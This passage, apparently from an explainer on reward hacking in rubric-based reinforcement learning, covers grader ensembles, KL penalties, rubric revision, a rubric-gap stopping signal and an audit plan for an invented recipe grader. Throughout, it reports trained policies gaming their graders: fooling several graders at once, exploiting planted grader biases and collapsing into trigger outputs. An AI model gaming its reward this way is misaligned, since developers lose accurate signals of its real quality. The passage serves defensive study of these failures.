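Using the trusted check as part of the reward requires far more ratings. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one every ten steps let a stalled policy improve again, but more slowly. To prevent a complete collapse, the correct checker had to supply the reward every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. At that rate, with 256 recipes per step, cooks would have to rate 38,400 recipes in a 300-step run. Their verdicts would also no longer be a held-out check, because the policy would be training on them.

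### Several graders and penalties for drift

Adding graders helps less than you would expect from their number. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes, because they made many of the same mistakes. Some methods give less weight to graders whose errors overlap. In one study, such a method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two of the empty strings. In another, such a method closed at most 11% of the gap between the existing votes and truly independent ones. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdict. Zhou trained one on the combined verdict of three graders, and the policy learned to fool all three.

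A penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) is also a weak defence by itself. The run that ended in "Thought Process:" had one, with a weight of 0.01, and a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiment either. The penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, including improvements, so a stronger one can also limit real progress. Lyu, Zhao and Qin used no KL penalty, and their study doesn't show whether one would have stopped the exploits or only delayed them.

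### Revising the rubric

When a grader wrongly credits a criterion, the wording of the criterion may be partly responsible. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrong credits from their four main training runs by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer implied or left out.
- In 29%, the answer covered a related point or the general topic instead of the exact claim.

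The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Rewriting criteria could therefore help with either grader, though the study didn't test that. In the recipe rubric, "the chicken reaches 74 °C and rests before serving" should be split into two checks, and "the recipe addresses the peanut allergy" should become "no ingredient or step contains peanuts".

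A better grader can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi report that even after Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong grader, models that judged the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, which encouraged the policy to add more of it.

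Two recent proposals aim to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and presents this as a complement to methods that act during training. Dropping criteria at random can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, such as the salt in the noodle dish, so for the recipe grader, repairing the rubric should come first.

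### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping can preserve a good policy if the developer has a signal beyond the grader's score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second grader.

The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

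Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap, $\Delta$, is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. If $\Delta$ stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria, even if its reward is still going up.

In four runs, the gap correlated with the stronger graders' panel score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. That is promising, but 100 steps is a wide margin when the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200. The signal also depends on the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so it did not reveal the problems that judges without a rubric noticed.

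### An audit plan for the recipe grader

Before training, the developer of the recipe grader could work through these steps:

1. Send the grader 20 empty replies to each of 50 requests. They should include single symbols, "Here is your recipe:", a list of headings with nothing under them, and a copy of the user's request. Code can reject any reply without ingredients and steps, but the grader should still see all of them in the test.
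2. Run the planted-flaw test and record the false acceptance rate for each kind of flaw separately.
3. Have the starting policy write about 4,000 recipes for the requests planned for training, with the hardest ones as a separate group. Count how often each flaw appears. If a flaw never appears in 4,000 recipes, its true frequency is probably below 0.1%.
4. Have a cook read the 50 recipes with the highest scores and add any new kind of flaw to the list.

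The developer can then calculate the exposures. In the invented example below, the policy writes 256 recipes per step, and the grader passes 60% of those written for hard requests.

| Flaw | Share of recipes | Wrongly passed | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact but unsafe temperature for the chicken | 2% | 90% | 4.6 |
| Two tablespoons of salt | 2% | 55% | 2.8 |
| A "peanut-free" label on a dish with peanut butter | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |
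| An opening line and no recipe | 0.05% | 70% | 0.1 |

The chicken error is the most urgent, and adding a safe temperature to the grader's rubric may fix it. The salt error has the second-highest exposure, but the grader passes recipes with it less often than average, so training should make it rarer. The false label is less common, but it has the highest acceptance rate and could become the most common error later. The developer should fix it before training as well, then repeat the measurements with the new rubric.

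The next step is a trial run, preferably repeated with different random seeds, since the same setup can lead to exploitation in one run and not in another. A trial that shows no exploitation in 300 steps doesn't rule it out in a longer run. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave graders eight known biases, and policies exploited six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478.

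Every 25 training steps, cooks rate 100 new recipes without knowing which step they come from. The recipes answer a fixed set of requests that the policy doesn't train on. A 300-step run requires 1,300 ratings, including 100 for the starting policy. If about two-thirds of the recipes are sound, each check has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The cooks should therefore also read the highest-scoring recipes from each check and note any pattern that is becoming more common, such as a safety claim in the introduction.

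The developer should write down the stopping rule before the run begins. The rule could be to stop if the cooks' pass rate falls at two checks in a row while the grader's rises, and then return to the version the cooks rated highest. The developer should also pause the run if even one recipe could harm someone with an allergy, whatever the averages are.
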